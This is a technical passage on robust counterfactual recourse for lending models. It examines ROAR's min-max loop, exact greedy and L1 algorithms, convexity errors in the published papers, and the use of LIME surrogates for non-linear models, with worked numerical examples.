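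A toy network with two hidden units shows how far off that can be. Each unit outputs its internal value if that value is positive and zero otherwise. For a particular x the internal values are 0.5 and −0.3. The score is the first output minus three times the second, plus 0.1, so it is currently 0.6. Suppose an update can shift each unit's intercept, and with it the internal value, by up to 0.5. The second unit outputs zero and would still do so after any small shift, so its gradient is zero and the ascent never changes its intercept. The ascent lowers the first unit's value to 0 and stops at a score of 0.1, which suggests that x is valid in the worst case. But also raising the second unit's value by 0.5 brings it to 0.2 and lowers the score by another 0.6, so the true worst-case score is −0.5.

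Repeating the ascent from random starting points makes it more likely to find the worst case. In the toy network, a start chosen uniformly from the box activates the second unit one time in five, and the ascent then finds the true worst case. Ten independent starts would find it with 89% probability. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the worst case, so no number of restarts guarantees finding it.

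Any error in the ascent makes x look more robust than it is. If the ascent finds allowed weights under which the model rejects x, those weights prove that x fails, but x may still fail under weights that the search missed. A guarantee requires a lower bound on the score over the whole set of allowed weights, which interval arithmetic or integer programming can provide. Kyaw and colleagues use projected gradient ascent wherever they cannot compute the worst-case model analytically, so the worst-case validity they report in those cases is an upper bound on the true value.

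Local maxima can occur even in logistic regression when a single set of weights is chosen to do the most total harm to many applicants, as in Kyaw and colleagues' test with one worst model per dataset. Suppose two counterfactuals have the same score and differ only in one standardised feature, which is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. If only this feature's weight can change, lowering it hurts the first counterfactual and raising it hurts the second. Their total loss is highest at the two ends of the allowed range and lowest in the middle, at δ = 0. The gradient there is zero, so gradient ascent starting from that point stays there and returns the least harmful weights in the set.

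## Updating the counterfactual, the outer minimisation

Once ROAR has the worst weights for a counterfactual, it moves the counterfactual to lower the loss under those weights. The move can change which weights are worst, so ROAR finds them again and repeats. Upadhyay and colleagues run this loop for each applicant:

1. Start with x = x0.
2. Find the allowed δ that gives x the largest loss.
3. Hold δ fixed, and compute the gradient with respect to x of the loss under the changed weights plus λ · cost(x, x0).
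4. Move x a short distance against the gradient.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the objective has settled.

Take the lender with w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the applicant at x0 = (1, 1), and a box of radius 0.2 that includes the intercept. Both features are positive, so the worst weights are (1.8, 0.8) with an intercept of −4.2, and the worst-case score is −1.6. The gradient of the log loss with respect to x is

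−(1 − σ) · (w + δ),

where σ is the approval probability under the worst weights. A score of −1.6 gives σ = 0.168, so the gradient is −0.832 · (1.8, 0.8), or about (−1.50, −0.67). With a step size of 0.1, x moves to about (1.15, 1.07). The worst-case score rises to −1.28 and the loss falls from 1.78 to 1.52.

The cost does not affect this first step. The L1 cost of a feature has a slope of −1 below the feature's starting value and +1 above it. At the starting value, the slope is undefined, and software normally uses 0. From the second step on, the cost pulls each feature that has moved towards its starting value with strength λ. With λ = 1, the second gradient is about (−0.41, 0.37), which takes x to (1.19, 1.03). The first feature keeps rising, but the second moves back towards its starting value because its weight is too small to offset the cost.

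### Why the loop can hold δ fixed

Step 3 treats the worst δ as a constant, even though it depends on x. This is justified by a theorem that John Danskin published in a 1967 book on allocating weapons. Let φ(x) be the largest loss at x over the uncertainty set Δ. The theorem requires Δ to be closed and bounded, and the loss to have a gradient in x that varies continuously with both x and δ. If exactly one δ attains the maximum at x, then φ is differentiable there, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss with that δ held fixed.

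We can check this directly for linear models. Under an L2 ball, the worst-case score is w·x + b − α‖(x, 1)‖₂. Its gradient is w − αx/‖(x, 1)‖₂, where the second term is the worst change to the feature weights. Under a box, the worst δ stays constant for small moves and changes only when a feature changes sign.

If several δ tie for the maximum, φ can have a kink. Under a box, such ties occur when a feature is zero, because its weight then has no effect on the score, and a search over standardised features may well cross such points. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) points out, for changes in the data rather than the weights, that the gradient at one of the tied maximisers is then only a subgradient. For a convex function, a subgradient at x is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at x and never rises above it.

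Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a small step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss if that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, whatever the step size.

The same thing can happen to a counterfactual. Suppose an applicant can change only one feature, which starts at 0 and has a weight of 0.1, and the rest of the worst-case score comes to −1. With a radius of 0.2, the weight can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, and all these weights give the same score when the feature is 0. If the solver returns −0.1, the gradient step lowers the feature, but the worst weight for a negative feature is 0.3, so the worst-case score falls. If the solver returns 0.3, the step raises the feature,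 the worst weight becomes −0.1 and the score also falls. Since moving the feature in either direction lowers the score, the best choice is to leave it at 0.

Small steps do little harm here, since a step size of 0.1 moves the feature by only about 0.02. Minimising the objective completely against each δ before looking for the next one would be much worse, because with λ = 0.01 the feature would jump between −32 and 14.6 for ever. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this kind of alternation may fail to converge in adversarial training too, even for a linear classifier.

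Danskin's theorem also assumes an exact solution to the inner maximisation. Linear models have one, but for neural networks the search for the worst weights may stop too early or at a local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the outer step can then go in a misleading direction. In the toy network with two hidden units, gradient ascent missed the worst case because the second unit was switched off. The gradient with respect to x then has no term for that unit either, so the outer step may move x in a direction that switches the unit on and lowers the score. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because the inner maximisation isn't solved exactly, but reports that the training works well in practice. This gives some support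 for using an inexact inner step, but it doesn't show that any particular counterfactual is valid in the worst case.

### What λ does to the result

In the example, the exact min-max solution changes only the first feature, by an amount that depends on λ:

| λ | Cost | Score today | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.53 | −0.22 |
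| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 3.93 | 2.83 |

With λ = 1, the counterfactual works on the current model but fails under the worst-case weights. It passes under those weights for any λ up to 0.9, where it only just passes. With λ = 0.1, the applicant has to make a change of 2.46, although 0.889 would have been enough.

The threshold of 0.9 is half the first feature's worst-case weight of 1.8. A small increase in that feature lowers the loss at a rate of 1.8 · (1 − σ) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, and the minimum lies where the two rates are equal. On the boundary σ is one half, so the rates are equal there when λ = 0.9. The right λ therefore depends on the model's weights and the radius, so a value that worked for one lender is little guide for another.

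For their main experiments on logistic regression, with a radius of 0.5, Kayastha and colleagues followed Upadhyay and colleagues in choosing the λ that maximised base validity, the share of counterfactuals that the current model classifies as approved. This gave λ = 1 for the synthetic data and the small-business loans, and values between 0.5 and 0.7 for the German credit data. But base validity is the wrong thing to maximise if the aim is robustness. In the example, it is equally high for every λ up to about 1.20, although at λ = 1.2 the counterfactual clears the current boundary by only 0.01. In a separate test of validity after an update, Kayastha and colleagues found that raising ROAR's λ from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.3 lowered validity, while reducing λ to 0.05 made no difference.

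For a linear model, a better rule is to lower λ until the counterfactual passes the worst-case test, which compares its score with the largest possible drop, and then search between the last λ that failed and the first that passed. If the minimisation is solved exactly for each λ, lowering λ never lowers the worst-case score, so each trial rules out part of the range. The largest λ that passes gives the lowest cost of any that pass.

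The lender should search for λ separately for each applicant. Suppose a second applicant has the same data but can change only the second feature, whose worst-case weight is 0.8. With λ = 0.9, any change would add more to the distance penalty than it takes off the loss, so the best solution is to leave the data alone. This applicant would need λ = 0.4, which raises the second feature from 1 to 3 and gives a worst-case score of exactly zero. A lender that used 0.9 for everyone would miss this robust counterfactual.

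### Is the problem convex?

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a search that moves downhill cannot get stuck in a poor solution. How far one can trust the loop therefore depends on whether ROAR's problem is convex.

For logistic regression with the log loss, the outer minimisation problem is convex. For any fixed δ, the score is linear in x and the log loss is convex in the score, so the loss is convex in x. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss over δ is too, and adding the convex L1 cost preserves convexity.

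Kayastha et al. and Kyaw et al. nevertheless describe the problem as non-convex even for linear models, and each paper offers a proof by example. Both examples contain the sign error already noted in the formulas for the worst weights, and correcting it removes the non-convexity.

The example of Kayastha and colleagues has one feature x that starts at 1. The current weight and intercept are both 0, the uncertainty set is a box of radius 0.5 and λ is 1. The loss is exp(−2s), where s is the score, although the paper calls it the squared loss. The paper gives the feature a worst weight of +0.5 · sgn(x), which leads to the objective

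exp(1 − |x|) + |x − 1|.

With −0.5 · sgn(x), as the paper's own Lemma B.3 requires, the objective becomes

exp(1 + |x|) + |x − 1|.

| x | Objective as published | Objective with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 | 9.39 |
| 0 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.39 |

The published function is not convex, because its value at 0 is above the average of its values at −1 and 1. The corrected function is convex, because it is the sum of two convex functions. The correction also moves the minimum from x = 1 to x = 0, where the uncertain weight has no effect.

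Kyaw and colleagues use the same starting point with an L1 ball, under which the worst update changes either the weight or the intercept. Their published objective contains exp(−|x|) when |x| is at least 1 and the constant e otherwise, so it drops from 2.72 to 0.37 as x reaches 1. The maximum loss over the allowed models cannot jump, because a small change in x changes the loss under every allowed model only slightly. Correcting the sign gives exp(|x|) in place of exp(−|x|), so the two pieces meet at e and the function is convex.

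Another part of the first paper also implies that the whole problem is convex. To prove that their algorithm is optimal, Kayastha and colleagues use the observation that the price rises linearly with the cost and is a convex, decreasing function of the worst-case score. The worst-case score is the minimum of linear functions of x, so it is concave, and a convex, decreasing function of a concave function is convex.

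The squared loss (1 − σ)², which compares the approval probability σ with 1, is not convex in the score below about −0.69, where many rejected applicants start. The probability curve is so flat there that a small improvement hardly changes the loss. In the lender example with λ = 0.45, staying at x0 gives an objective of 0.69, while raising the first feature by 0.889 lowers it to 0.65 and brings the worst-case score to zero. But a search that takes small steps from x0 returns to it, because the loss there falls at a rate of only 0.42 as the first feature rises, which is less than λ. A neural network can create similar local minima with any loss, because its score is not linear in x.

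Both papers used the log loss in their experiments, so for logistic regression ROAR was solving a convex problem. Upadhyay and colleagues do not guarantee that their loop reaches the global minimum, and Kayastha and colleagues correctly note that fixed step sizes do not guarantee this when the objective has kinks. Poor results from ROAR on linear models with the log loss are therefore due to how the loop runs, which the user can fix.

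### Signs that the loop has gone wrong

One common sign is a feature that keeps changing after the objective has almost settled. In the example with λ = 1, the exact solution leaves the second feature at 1. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the loop lowers this feature by about 0.06 per step when it is above 1 and raises it by about 0.14 when it is below 1, so it keeps moving between roughly 0.95 and 1.14. A smaller step size narrows this range, but the feature settles at 1 only if the steps shrink towards zero.

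A better remedy is proximal gradient descent, which treats the cost separately. It takes the gradient step on the loss alone, then reduces each feature's total change by λ times the step size, stopping at zero. In the example, the first gradient step would change the features by 0.150 and 0.067. Reducing both by 0.1 leaves 0.050 and 0, so the second feature stays at exactly 1. The method handles the kinks in the cost, but the steps still have to shrink to handle the kinks that arise when the worst weights switch at zero.

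Advice that changes every feature slightly is another warning sign. Kyaw and colleagues saw ROAR do this on lending data when λ was very small, counting a feature as changed if it moved by at least 0.01. The optimiser is probably partly responsible. Upadhyay and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each feature's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by almost the full learning rate, however small the feature's weight. With 28 features and a learning rate of 0.01, all 28 can count as changed after one step.

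A small λ then makes these changes slow to undo. With λ = 0.1 and ordinary gradient steps of 0.1, the second feature in the example rises above 1.5 within 20 steps, because at first raising the score lowers the objective by more than the distance penalty raises it. The exact solution leaves the feature at 1, but the pull back is weak, so the return takes more than 100 further steps. A rule that stops the search once the objective changes by less than 0.001 per step ends it while the feature is still above 1.5. If rerunning the search with a much stricter tolerance moves x, the first run stopped too early. Since the problem is convex, starting from several points should also lead to the same objective value.

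Rounding after the search can also invalidate a counterfactual. Models usually encode a category, such as housing type, as several features, with one set to 1 and the others to 0. The gradient search treats these features as continuous and may return 0.6 for one type and 0.4 for another. The usual repair sets the larger to 1 and the smaller to 0. If their weights are 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, this lowers the score by 0.4 and invalidates any counterfactual with a smaller margin. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that a smaller λ could make up for such losses. When there are only a few categories, it is more reliable to run the search once for each permitted category, with that category fixed, and keep the result that changes the input least while passing the worst-case test. A counterfactual needs testing again after rounding or any other repair.

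### The outer loop in robustx

robustx uses the squared difference between the worst-case score and 1 in its outer step instead of the log loss, which changes the results. This loss is convex in the score, unlike the squared difference between probabilities.

The target of 1 adds a fixed safety margin to the protection against the worst weights. With a radius of 0.2 and the library's default λ of 0.01, the exact solution in the example has a worst-case score of 0.997 and a cost of 1.44, which is 62% higher than necessary. The target also limits how far the applicant has to move when λ is small. With the log loss, the same λ would give a cost of 3.77. A λ taken from a paper that used the log loss therefore has a different effect in robustx, and users need to choose a new value.

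The target also depends on how the data label the two outcomes. If rejection is 1 and approval is 0, the desired scores are negative and the code changes the target from 1 to 0, which is the decision boundary, so the margin disappears. For any λ above zero, the cost term then keeps the exact solution slightly on the rejected side under the worst weights. The simplest way to avoid this is to relabel the data so that approval is 1.

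The loop stops when the objective changes by 0.0001 or less between two steps. It has no limit on the number of steps, so persistent oscillation could keep it running indefinitely. It computes the objective before moving x and returns x after the move, so it never evaluates the objective at the point it returns. It also does not check whether that point gets the desired outcome from the current model or the worst allowed model.

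The missing check matters most when λ is large. In the example, the exact solution fails in the worst case once λ exceeds 3.6, and the code would return it in the same format as a valid counterfactual. A user should apply the worst-case test for a box before giving the result to an applicant.

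## Exact algorithms for linear models

ROAR's gradient loop approximates the min-max solution, and its accuracy depends on the step size and the stopping rule. For linear models, two newer algorithms compute the solution exactly by using formulas for the worst-case weights. One handles weight changes within an L∞ ball (a box), and the other handles changes within an L1 ball.

### The greedy algorithm for the L∞ ball

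Under a box of radius α that includes the intercept, the worst-case score has a separate term for each feature:

b − α + Σᵢ (wᵢxᵢ − α|xᵢ|).

Moving a feature in the helpful direction raises this score, per unit of change, by the absolute value of its worst weight, wᵢ − α·sgn(xᵢ). The L1 cost charges the same for a unit of change in any feature, so the applicant gains most from the feature with the largest worst weight. Kayastha and colleagues build a greedy algorithm on this, meaning one that always takes the step that looks best at the time:

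1. Start with x = x0 and compute its worst weights.
2. Pick the feature whose worst weight is largest in absolute value.
3. Find the change in this feature that minimises the loss plus λ times the cost, with the weights and the other features held fixed.
4. If this change does not take the feature past zero, make it and stop.
5. Otherwise, move the feature only as far as zero and update its worst weight, which differs on the other side. If the new weight has the opposite sign, going further would do harm, so drop the feature from the search. Return to step 2.

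With the log loss, step 3 has a closed-form solution. If v is the absolute value of the worst weight, the feature should move until the worst-case score reaches log(v/λ − 1). The feature should not move if the score is already higher or if v is no larger than λ.

For the lender with w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the applicant at (1, 1), a box of radius 0.2 and λ = 0.9, the worst weights are 1.8 and 0.8, and the worst-case score is −1.6. The first feature has the larger weight, and its target score is log(1.8/0.9 − 1) = 0. The algorithm therefore raises that feature by 1.6/1.8 = 0.889 and stops after one step at (1.889, 1).

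An applicant who starts at (−0.5, 1) needs step 5. While the first feature is negative, the most damaging update raises its weight to 2.2, which gives a worst-case score of −4.5. Step 3 would move the feature to 1.71, but the worst-case weight for a positive value is 1.8, so the worst-case score at (1.71, 1) is −0.32. The algorithm instead stops the feature at zero, changes the weight to 1.8 and solves step 3 again. The feature then rises to 1.889, where the worst-case score is zero.

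Kayastha and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the global minimum for generalised linear models, which pass a linear score through a non-decreasing function, as logistic regression does. Suppose another counterfactual with the same cost were better. It would have to change one feature more than the algorithm did and another feature less. Shifting a little of the change from the first feature to the second would keep the cost the same and raise the worst-case score, so the other counterfactual could not be optimal. This works because a feature's worst weight can only become less favourable as the feature passes zero, so the algorithm never needs to undo an earlier step.

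For counterfactuals with different costs, the proof also requires a loss that is convex in the score. The log loss is convex in the score, but the squared error of the approval probability is not. The theorem covers the purely robust problem and the problem of relying completely on a predicted model, but not the paper's proposed mixtures of the two.

Two details of the pseudocode need care. It starts with every entry of the weight list open to change. If that list includes the intercept, the largest worst weight in the example is the intercept's, −4.2, and the algorithm would try to change the constant 1 that the intercept multiplies. The intercept therefore has to stay out of the search, although the update can still change it. The pseudocode also detects a sign change by comparing sgn before and after a step, with sgn(0) defined as 0. Read literally, this rule counts any move away from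 zero as a sign change, so the algorithm keeps returning the feature to zero. According to the accompanying text, the feature should be able to keep moving.

The algorithm sets every feature it changes to exactly zero, except possibly the last, which it moves as far as needed to reach the required score. If the features are standardised, zero is the average, so the applicant has to bring some features to the average and move a single one as far as necessary. That could mean an income several standard deviations above the average, which few applicants could reach.

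Upper and lower limits on each feature are easy to add, because the algorithm can stop at a limit and go on to the next feature. Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) cannot raise the first feature above 1.8. With λ = 0.4, the algorithm raises it to 1.8 and then raises the second feature to 1.2. The total cost is 1, and the worst-case score is zero. This version is still exact, because changing a feature that has reached its limit cannot improve the score any further.

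### One convex problem per attack for the L1 ball

Under an L1 ball, the worst update changes only the weight on the entry of (x, 1) with the largest absolute value. With d entries, there are 2d possible worst updates, because each weight can go up or down. Kyaw and colleagues solve one convex problem for each update and keep the counterfactual with the lowest objective value. Each problem must consider only the x for which its update is the worst one. Otherwise, the lowest value could come from pairing a counterfactual with an update that barely affects it.

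In the example, raising the intercept is never the worst attack, which leaves five cases. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.9, they give:

| Attack | Best x for which this attack is the worst | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First weight falls to 1.8 | (1.667, 1) | 1.29 |
| Second weight falls to 0.8 | (1.22, 1.22) | 1.42 |
| Intercept falls to −4.2 | (1, 1) | 1.46 |
| Second weight rises to 1.2 | (1, −1) | 5.04 |
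| First weight rises to 2.2 | (−1, 1) | 7.01 |

The solution is (1.667, 1), which has a worst-case score of zero.

With an L1 ball, the best advice can be to spread the change over several features, because an attack on one weight does the most damage when one feature stands out. If the second weight were 1.9 instead of 1, raising the first feature alone would add 1.8 to the worst-case score per unit of change. Raising both features by one unit each would add 2 + 1.9 − 0.2 = 3.7, or 1.85 per unit. In general, changing a second feature as well helps if its weight is within α of the largest, so a larger radius tends to spread the change over more features.

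### The theorem fails for p between 1 and infinity

The algorithm of Kyaw and colleagues assumes that the worst update changes a single weight, which holds in general only for the L1 ball. They nevertheless state their optimality theorem for every Lp ball with finite p ≥ 1. Kayastha and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, also describe the theorem as covering all finite p.

The data point (1, 1) in their non-convexity example shows the problem. Its second entry is the constant for the intercept, and the radius is 0.5. Lowering one weight by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5. Under an L2 ball, an update can lower each weight by 0.354, since √(0.354² + 0.354²) = 0.5, and this lowers the score by 0.71.

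In the lender example, the algorithm would also return (1.667, 1) for the L2 ball. This point's current score is 0.33, but an allowed update could lower it by as much as 0.44, to a worst-case score of −0.10, which would invalidate the counterfactual. The true L2 solution for λ = 0.9 is about (1.749, 1), with a worst-case score of 0.05. The objective values of the two points are almost equal, at 1.346 and 1.343, so comparing only these values would hardly reveal the error. The error grows with the number of features. In the earlier case of 28 standardised features and a radius of 0.1, a counterfactual that only just passes the L1 test has a worst-case score of −0.44 under the L2 ball.

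The experiments in the paper use the L1 version of the algorithm, so this error does not affect them.

A user with an L2 ball can instead give the whole problem to a standard convex solver:

minimise log(1 + exp(α‖(x, 1)‖₂ − w·x − b)) + λ‖x − x0‖₁.

The expression inside exp is the worst-case score with its sign reversed. Modelling software such as the Python library CVXPY accepts this form directly. For another Lp ball, the user replaces the L2 norm with the dual norm Lq. A solver can therefore solve the L1 case as one problem instead of 2d separate problems.

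The constrained form of the problem, which needs no λ, becomes

minimise ‖x − x0‖₁ subject to w·x + b ≥ α‖(x, 1)‖_q.

The problem is a linear program for the L1 and L∞ balls and a second-order cone program for the L2 ball. Both are standard types of problem with reliable solvers. Limits on the features, or a rule that total debt cannot be less than mortgage debt, can be added as linear constraints.

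Someone who has only the L1 algorithm could run it with a radius of α√n, where n is the number of entries in (x, 1). This L1 ball contains the whole L2 ball, so the result is safe, but its cost is higher than necessary (0.81 instead of 0.72 in the example).

### How far ROAR falls short of the exact solution

Kyaw and colleagues compared the exact algorithms with ROAR on logistic regression models for the German credit data and the small-business loans. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and computed counterfactuals for the rejected applicants in the fifth, then averaged the results after holding out each part in turn. For ROAR they used the code of Upadhyay and colleagues, once with an L1 ball and once with a box. They calculated each counterfactual's price under its exact worst weights, so a mistake in ROAR's inner step could not make its results look better.

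Under the L1 ball, ROAR's average price was about 21% to 2,500% higher than the exact algorithm's, depending on the dataset, α and λ. Both methods had the same convex objective, so the gap comes from ROAR's optimiser failing to reach the minimum and is not evidence against the min-max formulation.

The largest percentages occur when λ is small, because the optimal price is then close to zero and a modest difference in loss becomes a huge percentage. They do not mean that applicants had to make changes 26 times as large. In the lender example with an L1 ball and λ = 0.01, the exact solution raises the first feature by 3.55 and has a price of 0.04. A search that stopped after raising it by 1.22 would have a price of 0.33, almost 700% higher, but its counterfactual would still have a worst-case score of 1 and would require only about a third of the change. Price measures how well a method minimised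 the objective, and when λ is very small, minimising the objective requires larger changes than most applicants need.

In the same experiments, Kyaw and colleagues also made a more useful comparison that separates cost from validity. They varied λ over the same range for every method and recorded the share of counterfactuals that were valid under the worst-case weights for that counterfactual. On the small-business loans with a radius of 0.5, the exact L1 algorithm had the best trade-off, with higher worst-case validity than the other methods at the same cost. It also reached 100% validity, which neither version of ROAR did. ROAR's L1 version used the same objective and range of λ as the exact L1 algorithm, so it must have missed counterfactuals that score better on that objective.

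The exact algorithms also changed far fewer features than ROAR, which changed all of them when λ was very small. Lowering λ did not affect how many features the exact algorithms changed on the small-business loans, and added only one or two on the German credit data. Few changes are enough because, as the greedy algorithm shows, the optimal advice under a box changes only one feature unless it helps to move a feature to zero first. ROAR's many small changes therefore come mostly from its optimiser, and they make the advice harder to follow without making it more robust.

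All the methods changed more features at a larger radius. For the box, this follows from the formulas. A larger α raises the gain from moving a feature towards zero and lowers the gain from moving it away, so it becomes better to move more features to their average before pushing one of them further.

### Run times and categorical features

The average time to compute one counterfactual on a laptop varied enormously:

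| Algorithm | German credit | Small-business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, L1 ball | 188 s | 668 s |
| ROAR, L1 ball | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Greedy, L∞ ball | 0.0001 s | 0.0001 s |
| ROAR, L∞ ball | 0.8 s | 1.5 s |

Kayastha and colleagues reported a smaller gap in their tests, where the greedy algorithm took about 0.001 seconds and ROAR one second. In both papers the exact solution for the box is also faster than ROAR, so there is little reason to use ROAR's loop for a linear model with that set.

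For the L1 ball, the exact algorithm was hundreds or thousands of times slower than ROAR. At 188 seconds each, counterfactuals for 10,000 rejected applicants would take one laptop about 22 days. Kyaw and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's run time growing with the number of features, and they used only 24% of the small-business data for these tests. If each feature counts once, 7 and 28 features give 14 and 56 problems. The number of problems cannot fully explain the run times, because each problem took 12 or 13 seconds, which is very slow for a convex problem with so few unknowns. Solving the L1 problem once with a standard solver should remove most of the delay, so the run times reflect this implementation more than the time an exact answer requires.

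Neither exact algorithm handles categorical features, such as the one in the German credit data that combines sex and marital status into five mutually exclusive values. Kyaw and colleagues rounded the categories after computing counterfactuals for these data. The highest levels of worst-case validity could no longer be reached, but at lower costs the trade-off between cost and validity hardly changed for any method. Rounding had less effect on the small-business loan data. Kayastha and colleagues removed the features that applicants cannot change before computing counterfactuals for the German credit data, and rounding the categories afterwards made their results only slightly worse.

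Even so, the optimality theorems no longer apply to a rounded counterfactual. A lender could avoid rounding by running the greedy algorithm once for each permitted combination of categories. At the speed Kyaw and colleagues measured, a thousand combinations would take about a tenth of a second. The result with the lowest objective value, including the penalty for any change of category, would also be an exact solution to the categorical problem.

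## Using LIME to extend the method to non-linear models

For a linear model, the worst-case drop in score, α‖(x, 1)‖_q, depends only on the counterfactual and the radius. The exact algorithms rely on this, but it doesn't hold for a neural network, which multiplies the weights of successive layers together. For example, a network with one hidden unit might have the score v·w·x while the unit is active. At x = 1, lowering both weights by 0.1 reduces the score from 1 to 0.81 if v and w are both 1, a drop of 0.19. If they are both 3, the score falls from 9 to 8.41, a drop of 0.59. The drop therefore also depends on the current weights and, in a larger network, on which units the update switches on or off.

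A tree ensemble, such as gradient-boosted trees, has no weights that multiply the features. It checks each case against a series of thresholds, such as whether income exceeds £30,000, and adds up the values it reaches. Retraining can change the number of thresholds, so there may be no fixed list of parameters to perturb. The score is also flat between thresholds, so the outer minimisation has no gradient to follow.

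Upadhyay and colleagues avoid both problems by running ROAR on a linear surrogate, a linear model that approximates the original model near the applicant. They build it with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 to explain individual predictions. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so the same procedure works for networks and tree ensembles. The combination is called ROAR-LIME.

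### How LIME builds the surrogate

The documentation of the LIME package and the copy of its source code in Hugging Face's *lime tabular* give the procedure for tables of numerical features:

1. Draw sample points, 5,000 by default, by varying each feature independently according to a normal distribution with that feature's spread in the training data. The first point is x0 itself.
2. Query the model for its output at every point.
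3. Give each point the weight exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is its straight-line distance from x0 in standardised features and h is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model that minimises the weighted sum of squared differences from the model's outputs. By default this is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. A sparse fit instead keeps a few features and sets the other coefficients to zero.
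5. Read off the coefficients and the intercept.

The surrogate's coefficients replace w in the min-max problem, and its intercept replaces b. Since the surrogate is linear, the exact algorithms also work on it. Kyaw and colleagues and Kayastha and colleagues both fit a surrogate at x0 and keep it for the whole search.

LIME fits its linear model to standardised features, so each coefficient gives the change in output per standard deviation of its feature. If ROAR works in the original units, the user has to divide each coefficient by that standard deviation and adjust the intercept for the features' means.

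### A one-feature example

Suppose a model has the score 2x − x² − 0.5 and the applicant is at x0 = 0, with a score of −0.5. Raising x increases the score until x = 1, then lowers it. The model approves values between 0.293 and 1.707. If LIME's samples are very close to x0, its surrogate is the tangent there, 2x − 0.5.

If the slope and the intercept can each change by up to α, the surrogate's worst-case score for a positive x is (2 − α)x − 0.5 − α. The smallest x that passes the worst-case test is therefore (0.5 + α)/(2 − α).

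| Radius α | Counterfactual | Surrogate's score | True score | Approved today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.00 | −0.06 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.389 | 0.28 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 1.778 | 3.06 | −0.10 | No |

Without a margin, the counterfactual fails because the true curve bends below the tangent. A radius of 0.2 compensates for this error. At a radius of 1.1, the search moves so far that the tangent no longer resembles the curve, and the surrogate gives a high score to a point that the model rejects. The current model approves the counterfactual for any radius between about 0.07 and 1.08, so a larger radius is not always safer. A single query to the real model would expose either failure.

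A user can also refit the surrogate as x moves. With α = 0.2, the tangent at 0.389 leads to 0.537, and further refits converge to 0.568. This answer is better than the first because, if an update lowered both the slope and the intercept of the true score by 0.2, the score would fall to −0.15 at 0.389 but only to zero at 0.568. With α = 1.1, the refitted search never converges, because no x could withstand such an update. The true model has robust counterfactuals only for radii up to 0.26, but the single tangent yields a supposedly robust one for every radius below 2.

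With 5,000 queries per fit, refitting LIME at each of 100 steps takes half a million queries for one applicant. Fresh random samples also change the objective a little at each step, so the stopping rule may never trigger. Drawing the random variations once and adding them to each new x avoids this. Even then, the overall problem is no longer convex, so different starting points may lead to different answers.

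### Settings that change the surrogate

The kernel width h controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the applicant, x0. By default, h is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and LIME centres its samples on the average of the training data instead of on the applicant. With many features, the surrogate therefore approximates the model near the average applicant. In standardised features, multiplying the normal sampling distribution by the kernel gives another normal distribution, centred at x0/(1 + h²). This centre is 64% of the way from the average to the applicant with one feature, 20% with the 7 features of the German credit data, and 6% with the 28 features of the small-business loans.

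*Robust Bayesian Recourse* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that features with a global influence can distort LIME's local explanations. The LIME package's default settings can cause this. An option in the package centres the samples on x0 instead, but with 28 features the weighted samples still have a standard deviation of 0.97 in each feature, so the kernel barely narrows the region.

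Reducing h works poorly with many features, because hardly any samples fall near x0. With 28 features and h = 1, the 5,000 samples carry about as much information as 89 equally weighted ones. Their total weight is also so small that ridge regression with a penalty of 1, the usual default, shrinks the coefficients to roughly an eighth of their proper size. Drawing the samples from a narrower distribution works better, but may require a custom sampler.

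Even with a suitable region, a least-squares fit need not match the model at x0. In the one-feature example, the default width gives the surrogate 2x − 0.86, whose score at x0 is −0.86 instead of −0.5. This error is harmless here because the surrogate's boundary, 0.43, lies inside the model's approved range. If the curve bends the other way, as in 2x + x² − 0.5, the same settings give 2x − 0.14. The counterfactual is then 0.07, which the model still rejects with a score of −0.36. A user can correct the mismatch at x0 by keeping the coefficients and resetting the intercept, but the curvature will still cause errors further away.

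The coefficients vary less between runs when LIME uses more samples. Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues warn in *Locally Invariant Explanations* that random sampling can give similar people drastically different explanations, which makes it hard to offer useful recourse. Halving the random error takes about four times as many samples, and a lender that uses a commercial model may pay for each query. It makes sense to repeat the fit with several random seeds before choosing a radius. If a coefficient varies by 0.1 between runs, a radius of 0.1 may cover little more than the sampling error.

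LIME's treatment of continuous features can reverse the recommended change. By default, LIME divides each continuous feature into quartiles and replaces the feature with an indicator that is 1 if a sample falls in the same quartile as x0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose higher income always helps and the applicant is in the lowest quartile. Being in that quartile lowers the chance of approval, so the indicator gets a negative coefficient. If ROAR then treats this coefficient as the weight on income, it will generate recourse that lowers the applicant's income. The user has to switch off this discretisation when using LIME for recourse.

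Categorical features have a similar limitation, because their indicators record only whether a sample has the applicant's current category. The coefficient for housing type, for example, is the average effect of leaving the current type for any of the others. To recommend a particular category, a lender would have to fit a separate coefficient for each one.

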